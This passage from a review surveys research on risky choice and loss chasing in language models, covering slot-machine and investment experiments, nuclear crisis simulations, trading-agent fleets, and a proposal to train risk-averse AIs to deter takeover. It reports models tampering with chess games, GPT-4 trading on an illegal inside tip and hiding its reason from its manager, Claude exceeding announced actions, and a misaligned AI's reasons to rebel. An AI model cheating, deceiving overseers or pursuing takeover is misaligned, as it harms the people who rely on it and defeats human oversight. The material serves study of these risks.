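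Training can, however, produce a model that takes more risk after losses within an episode. Suppose a model can play roulette for up to three spins. One policy never bets. Another stakes 1 on red, doubles the stake after each loss and stops at the first win. On an American wheel, the second policy finishes 1 ahead 85% of the time and 7 behind otherwise, an average loss of about 0.17. If training compares whole episodes in groups of two, doubling beats not betting 85% of the time and has an average advantage of 0.71. Training would therefore favour doubling, and the deployed model would double its bets whenever it was losing.

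The model would have learned to double because doubling usually wins and because the division hid how much it loses when it fails, though an observer might take this for a human dislike of accepting losses. Omitting the division would remove this incentive, unless the reward only recorded whether the model finished ahead. With such a reward, doubling would be better than not betting under any of these methods.

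## Language models in gambling and risky-choice experiments

In theory, training can teach a model to double its bets after losses. Experimenters can check whether trained models do this by giving them some money, a game in which players lose on average, and the option to stop.

### A slot machine and an investment game

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six models play a slot machine that won 30% of the time and paid three times the stake, so each dollar bet lost ten cents on average. They extended the work for the NeurIPS conference in 2026. Each game began with $100 and lasted until the model stopped or went bankrupt. In half the games every bet was $10, and in the other half the model chose a stake between $5 and $100. The prompt could include any of five short passages, which told the model to set its own target, told it to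 maximize its reward, hinted at a hidden pattern, stated the payout or stated the odds. Each model played 3,200 games.

In a second game, the investment task, the model could leave with its money at any time or choose among three gambles, each of which lost money on average. In the version for the two models with public weights, the least risky gamble paid 1.8 times the stake half the time, and the riskiest paid nine times the stake one time in ten. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in bankruptcy.

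| Model | Slot machine, $10 bets | Slot machine, model sets the bet | Investment, no target | Investment, model sets a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 21.3 | 16.1 | 49.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 6.3 | 5.9 | 33.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1 | 48.1 | 51.4 | 67.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 20.5 | 21.4 | 42.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4 | 72.3 | 7.0 | 10.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 | 5.4 | 10.6 | 10.9 |

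Letting the models choose their stakes led to more bankruptcies in every case, but this first comparison exaggerates the effect. With fixed $10 bets, a model has to lose at least ten rounds to go bankrupt, and the models stopped after an average of two to nine rounds, whereas a model that can stake $100 can lose everything in one round. About two fifths of Gemini 2.5 Flash's bankruptcies came from a single large opening bet, before it had any losses to chase.

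When Llama 3.1 8B set its own bets, it staked a total of $570 per game on average and lost $60 of its $100. That loss is close to the house's 10% share of the money staked, so the bankruptcies don't mean that the models found a game with worse odds. The few games that avoided bankruptcy ended with about $146 on average.

### Did losing make them raise their stakes?

Lee and colleagues measured loss chasing by the share of its balance that a model bet before and after each loss:

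rise = (next share − previous share) ÷ previous share

With any fall counted as zero, the average rise after a single loss was 58% when models chose their stakes and 10% when the stake was fixed.

The second figure shows that the measure is flawed, because a fixed stake cannot rise. A model that loses $10 of its $100 and bets $10 again has gone from betting 10% of its balance to betting 11.1%. Larger bets make the distortion worse. If a model loses $40 of its $100 and then cuts its stake to $30, it is betting half of its remaining $60, so the measure records a 25% rise although the stake fell by a quarter. The measure also counts falls as zero, so a model that varied its stakes at random would show a rise on average. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the share rises mechanically as the balance falls, and they interpret the measure as exposure to risk after a loss rather than as pure escalation.

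The share also rose after wins, by 28% on average. A win increases the balance, so the distortion is reversed here, and any rise in the share means a larger bet in dollars. Some of the models raised their bets mainly after winning, so like the Mannheim participants with paper gains, they did not have to be behind to take more risk.

### The freedom to change the stake

To separate the effect of choosing bets from the effect of betting more, Lee and colleagues gave three of the commercial models the same maximum stake and either required them to bet it every round or let them bet any amount up to it. The prompt included all five passages. With a $70 maximum, the models went bankrupt 45 percentage points more often when they could choose their bets, even though they bet less each time.

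Part of that gap came from games in which the model never bet. GPT-4o-mini bet in only 36% of games when every bet had to be $70, but in all of them when it could choose the amount. Gemini 2.5 Flash is the better test because it bet in every game under both rules. Its bankruptcy rate still rose from 20% with fixed bets to 62% when it could choose the amount.

A further experiment with Llama 3.1 8B added one freedom at a time.

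| Rule | Games with any bet | Bet again after first loss | Average rounds | Average stake | Bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenters set the stake at $70 | 61% | 18% | 1.0 | $68 | 2% |
| Model picks a stake once, up to $70 | 87% | 45% | 1.9 | $37 | 5% |
| Model picks every round, up to $70 | 97% | 100% | 15.9 | $31 | 85% |
| Model picks every round, up to $100 | 96% | 100% | 15.1 | $31 | 80% |

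Nearly all the increase came when the model could change its stake between rounds. Lee and colleagues conclude that this freedom matters because it lets the model make the decision in which loss chasing occurs. But the increase could have happened without the model raising its bets. Under the rules where it went bankrupt most often, it bet less per round and played about eight times as many rounds as when it chose its stake only once. A model that must bet $37 each round may stop when it has $63 left, while one that can switch to smaller bets can keep playing until the house's advantage bankrupts it. In the main experiment, with fixed $10 bets, the same model bet again after 94% of first losses.

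The experiment is therefore good evidence that the model kept gambling after losses, but much weaker evidence that it raised its stakes to win the money back.

### Targets the models set themselves

In the investment task, telling a model to set its own target raised the average bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%. Telling it to maximize its reward made no difference. The increase came almost entirely from the four commercial models, whose rate rose by about 25 percentage points. The rate for the two open-weight models rose by 2 points, which could be chance.

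Models with a target also chose the riskiest gamble more often, about 40% of the time instead of 29%, although it lost no more on average than the least risky one. These shares are uncertain for the GPT models, because many of their answers ended before stating a decision. A model trying to reach its target has some reason to choose the riskiest gamble, like the roulette player who needs $100 tonight, except that nothing happened when a model reached its target. Many models then raised the target. By a strict count, they did so in 25–37% of games in which the prompt asked for one, and almost never in other games.

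After losses, some models made getting back to the original $100 their new target. GPT-4o-mini, down to $70, cited "the need to recover from the previous loss" and aimed for $100. Claude 3.5 Haiku, with $66 left, wrote that it needed to gain at least $34. In some answers, the model used such a target to justify sharply raising the stake. In prospect theory's terms, the reference point stayed at the starting balance, though Lee and colleagues describe it as being reset. The theory predicts gambling when the reference point stays there after a loss. These answers are the closest thing in the study to a gamble for resurrection, but the researchers picked them from the riskiest conditions, so they don't show how common the reasoning was.

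### Telling the model to stop

Some prompts gave both the odds and the payout, which was enough to calculate that the slot machine was a bad bet. A 30% chance of receiving three times the stake returns only 90% of the stake on average. Giving both figures helped only a little, with bankruptcy rates 5–8 percentage points lower than for other prompts with the same number of passages.

A direct instruction helped much more. Lee and colleagues told five of the models that the game had a negative expected value and that stopping at once would maximize it. With stakes of up to $70, Gemini 2.5 Flash's bankruptcy rate fell from 32% to 2% and Gemma 2 9B's from 15% to zero. Llama 3.1 8B's rate fell from 82% but remained high at 47%.

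The wording around the game affected the two GPT models' results at least as much as the game itself did. Neither model went bankrupt in this experiment, with or without the instruction. With the same $70 maximum but all five passages in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini had gone bankrupt in 40% of games and GPT-4.1-mini in 56%.

### Single choices between gains and losses

Simpler experiments present one decision at a time. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reuses two problems from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper. In the first, a person receives 1,000 and chooses between a sure gain of 500 and an even chance of gaining another 1,000. In the second, the person receives 2,000 and chooses between a sure loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000. The final outcomes are identical, but most people take the sure gain in the first and the gamble in the second.

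Bini and colleagues found that larger and newer models answered six questions about preferences more like people do. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of them, while the older Claude 2 did so for one. Asking a model to think like a rational investor reduced the biases only modestly. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the larger ones may have given more human-like answers simply because their training data included more text about these famous questions.

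Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, wrote new problems to reduce this risk and gave them to 20 models and 360 people. The models fell into two groups, neither of which chose much like people. Reasoning models, trained to solve mathematical problems step by step, chose much like an agent that cares only about expected value. For GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlation with such an agent's choices was between 0.86 and 1. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was below 0.5.

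Turning gains into losses barely changed the choices of reasoning models, but it changed those of conversational models considerably, and more than it changed people's. Comparisons between pairs of open models suggest that mathematical training causes this difference, since a version of Qwen2.5 trained for mathematics behaved like the reasoning models and the conversational version did not. All the models followed expected value less closely when they saw a list of past outcomes instead of stated odds, and the conversational models moved furthest from it.

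In Bini and colleagues' study, larger 2024 models were more human-like, whereas these later models became more calculating with a different kind of training. But Kenneth Payne's 2025 study found that prospect theory often predicted language models' choices, including those of reasoning models, and that switching from gains to losses had a much larger effect in military scenarios than in civilian ones. His scenarios were narratives, so the models may have responded to the story as well as the numbers.

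Researchers often summarize such choices by fitting prospect theory's equations to them, but the results should be interpreted with caution. Ge and colleagues fitted two versions of the equations to their human data about equally well, yet the value curve's exponent was 0.87 in one version, close to Tversky and Kahneman's 0.88, and 0.04 in the other.

### Are newer models different?

The six models Lee and colleagues tested came out between mid-2024 and mid-2025, and all are small or low-cost versions. By late 2026 their developers had replaced them several times. One of the six, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also among the conversational models in Ge and colleagues' study, so its behaviour at the slot machine may be a poor guide to how a reasoning model would behave.

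The trend across model versions depends on which version the comparison starts from. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models*, compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with 747 people on 90 choices between a sure amount and a 50–50 gamble. Each model completed the task 30 times. GPT-4o gambled more than GPT-4, and GPT-4.1 gambled more still, reaching the human rate. Fitted loss aversion fell across these three versions, and GPT-4.1 gave losses slightly less weight than gains.

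On trials that offered only losses, the older versions avoided gambling more than their valuation of the outcomes could explain, and this avoidance was weaker in GPT-4.1. But the equations that Wang and colleagues used include only the amounts on offer, not the points a player had already won or lost, so this difference doesn't show that GPT-4.1 was more willing to gamble after a loss.

More recent models mostly follow expected value. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, tested nine chat models in June 2026 on 50-50 gambles for up to £12, some with only losses. Five of them, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3 Flash, took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it was better on average and at most 10% of the time when it was worse. The nine models' estimated loss aversion ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, where 1 means no loss aversion. The estimate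 for the students Tversky and Kahneman tested was 2.25.

In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (2026), Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues found the same drift over a longer period. They measured how many guaranteed tokens each model treated as equal to an even chance of 20 or nothing. The figure was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. A model that maximized its average payoff and took the sure amount in a tie would score about 9.5. The older models could usually calculate the average too, but details of the scenario were more likely to override it in their choices.

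Some new models are exceptions. GPT-5.6 Sol was neutral towards risk when about $10 was at stake, but at $10 million it would give up about 8% of the average payoff for certainty. Claude Opus 5 was cautious in many realistic scenarios, particularly about its own powers. In one, it chose to make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review for certain, rather than take an even chance of 80 or 10. Its answers also changed more than those of the other leading models when the wording changed in irrelevant ways. Its successor, Opus 5.5, declined to answer so often that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their comparisons.

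This benchmark includes much newer models than the slot-machine study, though not the strongest available by the end of 2026. Every bet is a single choice at even odds with no earlier losses, so it does not replace that study. Mikaelson and colleagues also note that the benchmark leaves out small chances of an extreme result, which matter most for safety.

### Expected value is no protection against ruin

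An agent that maximizes expected value will refuse Lee and colleagues' slot machine whether it is ahead or behind. It may still accept a serious risk of ruin when the odds are good.

In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave five models and 120 people a task in which a coin was hidden in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue. The player guessed the colour of the box holding the coin and staked a share of the available points. People bet around 25% when six boxes were one colour and four were the other, and they bet more as the odds improved. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet about 90% whatever the odds, and they scored highest.

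An agent that pursues a high average return may risk near-total loss in every round, even if it has never been behind. Suppose it repeatedly stakes 90% of everything it owns at even money, with a 60% chance of winning each time. Its wealth grows by 18% per round on average, so after ten rounds its expected wealth is more than five times what it started with. But after a typical run of six wins and four losses, it has less than 0.5% of its starting wealth. The average is high because of a few runs with hardly any losses.

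The same five models also did well on Li and colleagues' Iowa Gambling Task, where players draw cards from four decks and learn from the results. Two of the decks offer larger immediate rewards but lose in the long run. All five models avoided those decks better than a different group of 120 people did. So repeated play with real feedback does not by itself lead a model to chase losses, at least when the model can switch to a better option rather than having to stop playing.

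### Imitating a gambler

A language model that raises its bets after losing may be continuing a familiar story about a gambler, or it may have a preference that depends on gains and losses. A stable preference should persist when the wording or the game changes.

Dubedy (2026), in *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4.1 different identities and let it play slot machines for up to 50 rounds. As a poor person with $50, it played 37 rounds on average. As a rich person with $10,000, it nearly always stopped without betting. Dubedy interprets the poor character's persistence as the risk-seeking over losses that prospect theory predicts. But Dubedy told the poor character to "take calculated risks" and the rich one to "avoid unnecessary risk", and neither had lost anything when the game began. The result shows how readily the model plays an assigned role, but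 it is little evidence of what the model does without one.

Emotional language also predicts choices poorly. In 302 rounds on one machine, the poor character labelled itself cautious but its strategy risk-seeking. Marks and Vollberg asked models how winning or losing various sums would feel. When each sum came in a separate prompt, eight of the nine models rated gains clearly more strongly than equal losses, the reverse of loss aversion. That imbalance was largely absent from their choices, and a model's ratings did not reliably predict its decisions better than the amounts of money did.

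Lee and colleagues searched the models' explanations for words such as "recover" and "win back". In five of the six models, these words appeared 5 to 18 percentage points more often after losses when the model could set its bets. But the search did not distinguish arguments for chasing losses from arguments against it. In one sentence that would count as loss-chasing language, GPT-4.1-mini wrote that it might be tempted to bet more to recover its losses, but warned that doing so could use up its funds.

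They also tested imitation by including a sample game in the prompt. When it could choose any stake up to $70, Gemini 2.5 Flash went bankrupt in 21% of games after seeing a cautious example and 52% after seeing one in which the player escalated. A mistake in the balances made escalating look slightly more profitable than it was. The example made no clear difference to the other models, so copying the prompt explains little of their behaviour. They may still be copying patterns from their training text, because a sample game in the prompt doesn't remove those.

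The behaviour has some basis in the models' internal activity. Lee and colleagues isolated a pattern of activity in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B that separated unusually large bets from unusually small ones. Strengthening this pattern raised the models' bets, and removing it lowered them. The pattern could reflect a learned imitation of gamblers as easily as a preference.

Comparing the two games gives less support for the idea that models have a stable risk preference. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest bankruptcy rate of the six models at the slot machine when it set its own bets, at 72%, but one of the lowest in the investment task, at 7% without a target. The average loss per dollar bet was about the same in both games. The investment task listed leaving with the money as one of four numbered options, and this alone may have changed the model's behaviour.

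In Lee and colleagues' games, a model that had lost usually also had less money and a longer record than when it began, so their results cannot separate the effect of losing from the effects of those two changes. A narrower test would give a model $55 and the same slot machine in two versions of the prompt. In one, the model started with $100 and has a record of losses; in the other, it started with $55 and has an equally long record that left it even. A model that judges outcomes against its starting balance should bet more in the first version.

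## Language-model agents in simulated crises and live markets

The models playing the slot machine could stop at any time and keep what they had left. A side losing a war with a fixed end date can't do that, because stopping means defeat. Researchers have put language models in that position in simulated crises, and companies have let them trade at live market prices.

### A nuclear crisis with a deadline

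In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash lead fictional nuclear powers against one another. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. On every turn, both sides simultaneously chose from a ladder of 30 actions. Eight were concessions, ranging from symbolic gestures to complete surrender, and one was a return to the starting position. The rest ranged from diplomatic protests (3 on Payne's scale) through a limited nuclear strike (450) to all-out nuclear war (1,000). The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the numbers.

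The side that chose the higher action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of 5 points won the game outright. Nine games had no deadline apart from a general limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12, 15 or 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won.

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2's highest action per game had a median of 175, the level at which a side moves tactical nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline, the median was 900, a level between threatening the enemy's cities and preparing to strike them. The table shows each model's average action and its wins against the other two models.

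| Model | Average action, no deadline | Average action, deadline | Wins, no deadline | Wins, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Only GPT-5.2 changed much, and with a deadline it became about as aggressive as the other two models already were.

Two games ended exactly at the deadline with knockout nuclear strikes, which Payne describes as last-minute gambles by models facing certain defeat. GPT-5.2's reasoning in a contest over mineral rights, which it won, fits that description. It was behind on the last of 15 turns and wrote that "there is no future turn to recover". It recognized that using nuclear weapons could invite retaliation but ordered a limited strike because "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

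### Desperation or good play

That strike doesn't require any special attitude to losses, because GPT-5.2 was like a hockey team a goal down in the last minute, with little to lose by taking a risk. Its escalations weren't clearly long shots either. It won three quarters of the games in which it escalated sharply and lost all four in which it mostly held back. Twelve games are too few to be sure of the difference (chance alone would produce one this large about 6% of the time), but it is plausible because the scoring rule gave ground to the more aggressive side.

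In the game, a nuclear exchange weakened both sides' forces, but deaths did not affect who won. A model that played to win therefore had little reason to avoid nuclear war, and its choices are weak evidence of how it would weigh a real catastrophe.

GPT-5.2 stayed cautious in the games without a deadline, even though it was losing and often recognized that its position was getting worse. Loss-domain convexity should have favoured risk in those games too, so the contrast with its gambling under a deadline is better explained by the deadline and a winning threshold. Claude's behaviour in one of these games, which it won, is also consistent with this explanation. On turn 40, the last one allowed, Claude called its military position catastrophic and announced that it would move nuclear weapons forward, but then threatened GPT-5.2's cities instead.

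But the games with deadlines also had different stories. The games without deadlines were about alliances and shifts in power. In one scenario with a deadline, the enemy was preparing a nuclear attack and the side that struck first would probably survive. In another, defeat could mean execution for the country's leaders, and the prompt said that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. He mentions earlier rounds in which GPT-5.2 held back in the first-strike scenario when nobody enforced the deadline. That would suggest the deadline was the cause, but he gives no figures for those rounds.

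All-out nuclear war occurred three times, never on the final turn. Two of the wars came on turns 4 and 5 of first-strike games that could have lasted 15 turns. Time was not running out in those games, and the prompt had practically recommended an attack. The third war came on turn 19 of 20, when GPT-5.2 was behind.

Only the first of the three all-out wars, Gemini's, was deliberate. Under Payne's accident rule, any action at the nuclear level had a 5–15% chance of rising by one to three steps. In one game GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning (950), and in the other it chose a campaign of tactical strikes (725) that it tried to limit to military targets. Accidents turned both into all-out war. Using the actions GPT-5.2 chose in those two games, rather than the accidental results, lowers its median peak in games with a deadline from 900 to about 790. The accidents therefore explain its worst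 outcomes but not the overall jump in aggression.

No model chose a concession in roughly 650 decisions, though models returned to the starting position 45 times. Payne finds this alarming and suggests that training may have made models unable to capitulate, or that they treat any concession as ruining their reputation. A simpler explanation is that, under the rules, conceding normally gave territory to the opponent, and several prompts warned that backing down would bring further losses. Franz Joseph and Hirohito kept their thrones by making peace, but a losing model could save nothing comparable by settling.

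In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay describes hundreds of simulation runs of possible wars involving the United States and China. Most ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining. Sides tended to use nuclear weapons when they were about to lose a regional war, rather than when their state was close to collapse, and they usually limited that use. This fits the idea that losing sides gamble, but Keay gives no figures and does not say how often winning sides used nuclear weapons. He also gave the model military doctrine and historical cases, which may have suggested when a state would use nuclear weapons.

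Keay thinks the simulations by Payne, of King's College London, offer limited insight into real escalation. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) raises a narrower doubt because all of Payne's games were in English, and it asks whether the associations of another language could make models more restrained.

### Two fleets of trading agents

Trading agents can usually close a losing position, so they are a better test of whether a model gambles when it could stop. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes two fleets of them. The first had 3,505 agents, which spent their users' own cryptocurrency on 12 memecoins, tokens that people buy mainly to speculate, in February and March 2026. Only 16% of these agents finished with a profit. From June to August, a second fleet of several hundred agents traded perpetual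 futures, which are contracts that never expire and let a trader bet on a price with borrowed money. Most of its accounts held imaginary money but followed live prices.

The second fleet is more useful here because its agents could choose their leverage, the size of a position relative to the money behind it. Each user set a risk slider from 1 to 5. Each step up raised leverage by an average of 0.425, or about 1.7 across the full range. When users gave a leverage figure in their written instructions, the agents followed it closely. Median leverage was 5 in both calm and volatile markets.

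Barton and colleagues state that nothing else they measured, including an agent's recent profit or loss, affected the size of positions as much as the slider did. They give no estimate for the effect of recent losses, and an effect smaller than the slider's could still be dangerous. If an agent raised its leverage by 0.3 after each loss, each increase would be smaller than the effect of one slider step, but five losses in a row would take its leverage from 5 to 6.5. An agent could also chase losses by opening more positions. A user could chase losses through the agent by moving the slider up after a bad week, and the data would show only a change of setting.

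An exchange liquidates, or forcibly closes, a leveraged position that has lost nearly all the money behind it. The 205 positions liquidated, out of 6,400, accounted for 74% of gross losses. Of these, 128 belonged to agents that followed price trends and had the highest setting for trading frequency. Those agents held about 11% of all positions, and roughly 18% of their positions were liquidated, compared with 1.4% of everyone else's. Trend-following agents with lower frequency settings had no liquidations in 411 positions.

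Barton and colleagues conclude that this risk came from how users set up their agents, not from a series of bad decisions by the models. The concentration supports the claim about users' setup better than the claim about the models' decisions. An agent that trades constantly also has more chances to re-enter the market after a loss, so loss chasing could partly explain why this configuration was so dangerous. To test this, the researchers would have to compare each agent's next position after a loss with its next position after a gain, under the same settings.

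Making agents state the danger of liquidation did not help. In 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, they worked out how far the price could move before liquidation, but they took positions of the same size as when they didn't. Positions for which they stated this distance were liquidated 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the others. Barton and colleagues calculated that an automatic order to close each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points, though the fleet would still not have been profitable. About 60% of the improvement would have come from avoiding liquidations.

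All the authors work for DX Research Group, the company that built and operated both fleets. The company builds the software around the models, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that this software matters more than the model. But the authors also report that the second fleet lost money and did worse than ordinary traders on the same exchange, and that they had to retract three earlier findings. Their simulated accounts left out some trading costs and liquidated positions later than the real exchange would have.

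*LiveOption* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that traded options expiring the same day, with and without information about their accounts. Without it, the models made about half as many trades, but their average maximum drawdown, the largest fall from a peak, rose from 4.4% to 12.4%. So seeing the account seems to have limited losses overall, whereas hiding it should have made the agents safer if the sight of past losses makes them reckless. But this is poor evidence about how models respond to the loss itself, because the hidden information probably also included the positions a model held, and an agent that cannot see what it owns will struggle to control its risk.

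### Holding on to losing shares

Investors tend to sell shares that have gained value and keep those that have lost value, which economists call the disposition effect. Prospect theory can explain this if investors measure each share against its purchase price.

Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, looked for the effect in simulated markets made up only of language-model agents. They used 14 models, most released in 2024 or 2025. Each agent began with 100 units of cash and four shares, and traded for 20 rounds. Each share paid an average dividend of 0.7 per round and cash earned 5% interest, so a share was worth 0.7/0.05 = 14. The agents knew this, and knew that the experimenters would buy back every share for 14 at the end.

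When the price was above the average price an agent had paid, the agent was 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to be a net seller. An agent might keep a losing share because it expects the price to recover, so Ouyang and Sui also controlled for the agents' price forecasts. The difference then shrank to between 1.6 and 3.3 points, depending on the other controls, but remained statistically significant.

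Another problem is that Ouyang and Sui treated the four original shares as if each agent had bought them for 14, the share's true value. An agent that had bought no others therefore had a gain when the price was above true value and a loss when it was below. For that agent, selling at a gain and holding at a loss is good trading and does not require reluctance to accept a loss. Accounting for forecasts removes only part of this problem, because they are forecasts of the price at certain dates, not of the share's true value. A cleaner test would compare agents that paid different prices for the same share in the same round.

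Even a real disposition effect would fall well short of Leeson's behaviour. The agents could not borrow, and the test measured whether they sold, not whether they bought more of a falling share.

Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined another kind of persistence in *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, using a simulation with American share prices from 2024. Agents traded by either following price patterns or studying company accounts, and every ten trading days each agent decided whether to switch styles. With all four models tested, agents whose prompts described them as loss-averse were more likely to keep their style when their results worsened. But because the researchers had assigned the trait, this mostly shows that models can act out a role they are given, as GPT-4.1 did when a prompt made it a poor gambler.

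### Breaking rules to catch up

A losing agent may also cheat. In 2025 Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues told language-model agents to win against a powerful chess engine. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 often tampered with the game. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only when the researchers told them that normal play would not work. This suggests that some models cheat when honest play looks hopeless. But the researchers produced this effect by adding a sentence to the prompt, and the engine nearly always wins, so there are few games in which the agent was ahead for comparison. The instruction to win also makes this a threshold problem, because losing honestly achieves nothing.

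In an earlier experiment, reported in 2023, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn had GPT-4 act as a stock trader for a struggling company. It often used an illegal inside tip and then hid the reason for the trade from its manager, but it did this less often when they reduced the pressure on it. The pressure came from the company's poor results and warnings about its future as well as from the agent's own failure to find good trades, so GPT-4 may have been responding to what would happen next rather than to what it had already lost. It is also now a very old model.

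Agents also mislead and exceed limits when they aren't clearly losing. In Payne's simulation, which allowed bluffing, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of conflict. At higher levels, it went further than it had announced in 60–70% of cases. These figures don't separate turns when Claude was ahead from turns when it was behind. In the second trading fleet, agents often traded far more frequently than their users' settings called for because the users' written strategies demanded it, so a count of broken limits would include those agents even if they had never lost money.

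## Training agents to avoid gambles when they have little to lose

In Payne's war games, a losing model could not save anything by settling. The philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill think future AI systems could face a similar choice in real life. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), they propose giving those systems something to lose and training them to want to keep it.

They are concerned about a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Suppose its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If it pursues this goal openly, its developers will modify it or shut it down. They will do the same if it rebels and fails, so it loses almost nothing by trying. It therefore has reason to gamble even if it has suffered no past loss and has no special attitude to losses.

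Developers could instead pay the AI to cooperate and let it spend the money largely as it liked. If it rebelled and failed, it would lose the payments. But an AI that cares only about how many resources it gets on average across the possible outcomes, and thinks it has an even chance of taking over the universe, would cooperate only if it were paid more than half the universe. Thornley and MacAskill therefore want developers to train AIs for which each extra dollar matters less than the one before.

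### Why $394 could be enough

They recommend constant absolute risk aversion, the exponential utility described earlier for learning agents, applied to wealth. Wealth here means what the AI owns plus the present value of the payments it expects. Their main example uses

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

with w in dollars. The first $100 is worth 0.63 and the second $100 only 0.23. No fortune, however large, is worth more than 1.

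Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning vast resources and would otherwise leave it with nothing. If it cooperates, it thinks there is a 51% chance that humans will pay it the promised sum x and a 49% chance that they will pay nothing. It cooperates if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

which holds once x exceeds 100 × ln(51), or about $393.20. An offer of $394 is therefore enough. If the AI discounts future payments by 10% a year, that comes to about 10 cents a day.

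The same formula gives the payment needed for other beliefs.

| AI's estimated chance of being paid | 10% chance of takeover | 50% chance of takeover | 90% chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | $11 | $70 | $240 |
| 75% | $14 | $110 | No sum is enough |
| 51% | $22 | $393 | No sum is enough |

The AI's trust in the offer matters far more than the offer's size. If the AI thinks a takeover is at least as likely to succeed as developers are to keep their word, no offer will secure its cooperation, assuming it would gain enough from the takeover.

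The curve doesn't need to be this extreme. With a coefficient of 0.000001 instead of 0.01, the necessary payment rises to about $3.93 million, which Thornley and MacAskill think could still be affordable for a very capable AI. But with a coefficient above about 0.07, the AI becomes too risk-averse and would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than accept a 51% chance of $394.

Like the learning agents with exponential utility, this AI would ignore its past losses and would not take more risk as it got richer. For losses, its utility curve bends the opposite way from prospect theory's, so each further dollar lost reduces its utility by more than the last.

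### If the AI has a reference point

Training might instead produce an agent that judges payments against what it thinks it is owed. The 1992 equations show how much difference this could make, although nobody has observed an AI doing this. In this calculation, the agent has the median parameters and chooses between 400 for certain and an even chance of 1,000 or nothing.

| Reference point | Value of the certain 400 | Value of the gamble | Choice | Smallest certain sum it would accept |
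|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 194.9 | 183.6 | Takes the 400 | About 374 |
| 1,000 | −626.6 | −445.9 | Gambles | About 592 |

With a reference point of 0, the 400 is a gain and the agent keeps it. With a reference point of 1,000, the 400 is a loss of 600, and the gamble is the only way to avoid a loss. The agent switches to the gamble when its reference point passes about 525. The AI in Thornley and MacAskill's example has no reference point, so it would accept any certain sum above about $69, whatever it had expected.

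Theories differ on whether an agent's goals, expectations or present holdings set its reference point, so they also differ on how the agent would respond to pay. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying far more than the minimum, partly as a margin for error. Generous pay could backfire, however, if expectations set the agent's reference point and the developers later cut its pay.

Ordinary human caution about gains would not be enough either. Suppose the median agent has a reference point of 0 and must choose between a 50% chance of $1 billion and a 51% chance of a smaller payment. It would choose the second only if the payment were at least about $986 million. Its value curve flattens too slowly for it to accept a small payment, so the proposal needs a curve with an upper limit.

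### From small gambles to enormous ones

Developers cannot safely train an AI on real opportunities to take over the world, so they would have to train it on small gambles and hope that its caution carried over to much larger ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, including Thornley (2026), tested whether caution carries over in this way, using Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model.

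They trained the model on imaginary gambles with prizes of up to $100, using the curve with a coefficient of 0.01 to decide which answers were right. They then tested it with prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger, and told it to treat these sums as standing for correspondingly huge amounts of resources. In each test, the model chose between a "cooperate" option with a higher chance of a modest payoff and a "rebel" option with a lower chance of an enormous one.

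| Training method | How it works | Chose to cooperate at the highest stakes |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The model learns to imitate 1,000 worked answers | About 70% |
| Tie training | The same, but in 300 of the questions two or three options are equally good | About 70% |
| Direct preference optimization | The model learns from 600 pairs of answers, one cautious and one that maximizes the average payoff | 52% |
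| Activation steering | Researchers add a pattern linked to caution to the model's internal activity as it runs | 39% |

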